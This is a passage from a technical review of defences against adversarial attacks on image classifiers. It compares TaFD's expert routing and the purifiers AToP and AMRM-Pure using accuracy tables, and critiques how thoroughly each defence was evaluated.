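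| MNG | 0.3% | 4.4% | 7.1% | 10.5% | 21.2% | 8.7% |
| TaFD | 15.2% | 31.3% | 34.0% | 22.2% | 41.4% | 28.8% |

TaFD had the highest average in all six combinations of data set and network, by 4.3 to 10.7 points. Against StAdv, however, it gained less than 2 points over averaging the losses. Warps and on-manifold attacks were part of TaFD's training, so the tests show only that it can learn a wider set of attacks. They don't measure its robustness to a type of attack it has never seen.

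Average accuracy across attacks can hide a weakness that an attacker would exploit. Tramèr and Boneh therefore prefer worst-case accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the network withstands every attack on it. Xie and colleagues report averages, but worst-case accuracy can't exceed the lowest score on any single attack. In their seven-attack CIFAR-100 test with ResNet-34, it is therefore at most 13.6% for TaFD, 7.3% for the averaged loss and 1.8% for RAMP. TaFD's better balance across attacks could be useful to a defender, but its worst-case robustness is still low.

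The router is an obvious target, so Xie and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the grouping and tried to cause both a wrong class and a wrong group. The router's accuracy fell almost to zero for the ℓ∞ attack and ReColorAdv, but robust accuracy did not fall for any of the seven attacks. The researchers argue that fooling the router requires changing the perturbation's spectrum, which makes the perturbation weaker or easier for the new expert to handle. They also argue that the two goals favour different perturbations.

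This result does not show that the router is secure. An attack with an extra goal can be weaker than one that aims only at a wrong class, so a failed combined attack is weak evidence about the best possible one. The attacks also used a smooth approximation to the hard choice between experts, because that choice has no useful derivative. A stronger test would attack each expert separately and add a gradient-free method such as Square Attack. If images sent to the wrong expert are classified no less accurately, the experts may also be less specialised than their design suggests.

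Another gap is that Xie and colleagues tested each attack separately. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for a linear classifier in their model, combining weaker ℓ∞ noise with a smaller rotation or shift can do more damage than either attack at full strength. TaFD sends each image to one expert, but a colour shift with fine noise on top would not fit neatly into one group.

TaFD doesn't always give up ℓ∞ robustness for balance. With MobileViT-XS on CIFAR-100, it had the highest accuracy of any joint method under both the ℓ∞ attack (22.4%) and ACE (21.6%). But with ResNet-34 on Tiny ImageNet, MNG had a higher average than TaFD (14.1% against 12.2%), and TaFD kept only 5.8% accuracy under ACE.

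All these tests used 32×32 images, including Tiny ImageNet images that Xie and colleagues had shrunk. On full-size ImageNet images, norm-bounded perturbations have more of their energy at low frequencies, so they may be harder to distinguish from colour changes.

### Purifiers fine-tuned for classification

Another way to combine defences is to train the purifier on attacks and leave the classifier unchanged. Purifiers normally learn to produce realistic images, but a realistic image can still belong to the wrong class. AToP therefore adds the classifier's loss to the purifier's training objective:

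purifier loss = reconstruction loss + 0.1 × classification loss.

The best version of AToP adds Gaussian noise to the image, hides random patches and uses a generative network to rebuild the image. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on adversarial examples made with the single-step fast gradient sign method.

The noise helps prevent the purifier from learning only the single-step attack. A version that hid patches without adding noise kept 91.99% accuracy under that attack but only 39.45% under 1,000 steps of PGD. With noise, accuracy was 89.84% and 84.38%, respectively. These tests computed gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged, so the PGD figures are probably too high.

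*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that hides patches of an image and predicts them from the rest. Adversarial perturbations make these predictions worse, so the method adjusts the attacked image in small steps to reduce the prediction error, with a cap on the total change to each pixel. A second version first fine-tunes the prediction model on attacks computed against the purifier and classifier together, using the classification loss.

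The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning for the strongest version of each method, on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. Both groups fine-tuned on ℓ∞ attacks, so the ℓ2 attacks were new to the purifiers.

| Purifier | Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AToP | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 59.57% | 72.85% |
| AToP | AutoAttack, ℓ2 0.5 | 63.69% | 80.47% |
| AMRM-Pure | PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 50.57% | 62.13% |
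| AMRM-Pure | PGD, ℓ2 1.0 | 64.53% | 73.57% |

The gains carried over from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 attacks in both cases. Fine-tuning also raised AMRM-Pure's clean accuracy from 92.03% to 93.11%, whereas adversarial training usually lowers it. The fine-tuned version had 65.11% accuracy under an ℓ1 attack, compared with 44.30% for DiffPure.

AMRM-Pure had the more demanding test, with 200 PGD steps, 20 gradients per step and full gradients through the purifier. The fine-tuned version scored 75.83% under AutoAttack but 62.13% under PGD. The first score is well above the 63.35% of the best adversarially trained network in Dou and colleagues' comparison, and the second is slightly below it. Even the PGD score may overstate the system's robustness, because each purification step takes the sign of a gradient. The sign function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker's gradients can miss part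 of the purifier's response.

Neither group tested a colour attack or an attack confined to low frequencies. The only attack without a norm limit was StAdv. Against it, AToP kept 56.4% accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier, compared with 55.0% for DiffPure. This doesn't show whether fine-tuning helped, because Lin and colleagues don't report a StAdv score for the same purifier before fine-tuning. DiffPure's score also fell sharply when Kassis and colleagues attacked it with accurate gradients, so AToP's score needs the same check. The "unseen" attacks used to test AMRM-Pure were all norm-bounded. TARO, which also learns from examples of attacks, was tested against a low-frequency attack, but the test was fairly light.

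Fine-tuning might help against smooth perturbations that stay within the training budget. Both methods compute their training attacks through the purifier, so these attacks should tend to contain whatever the purifier fails to remove, including low frequencies. Large colour changes are harder to defend against because they exceed that budget. AMRM-Pure can also change each pixel only by a small, capped amount, so it can't fully reverse a larger colour shift.
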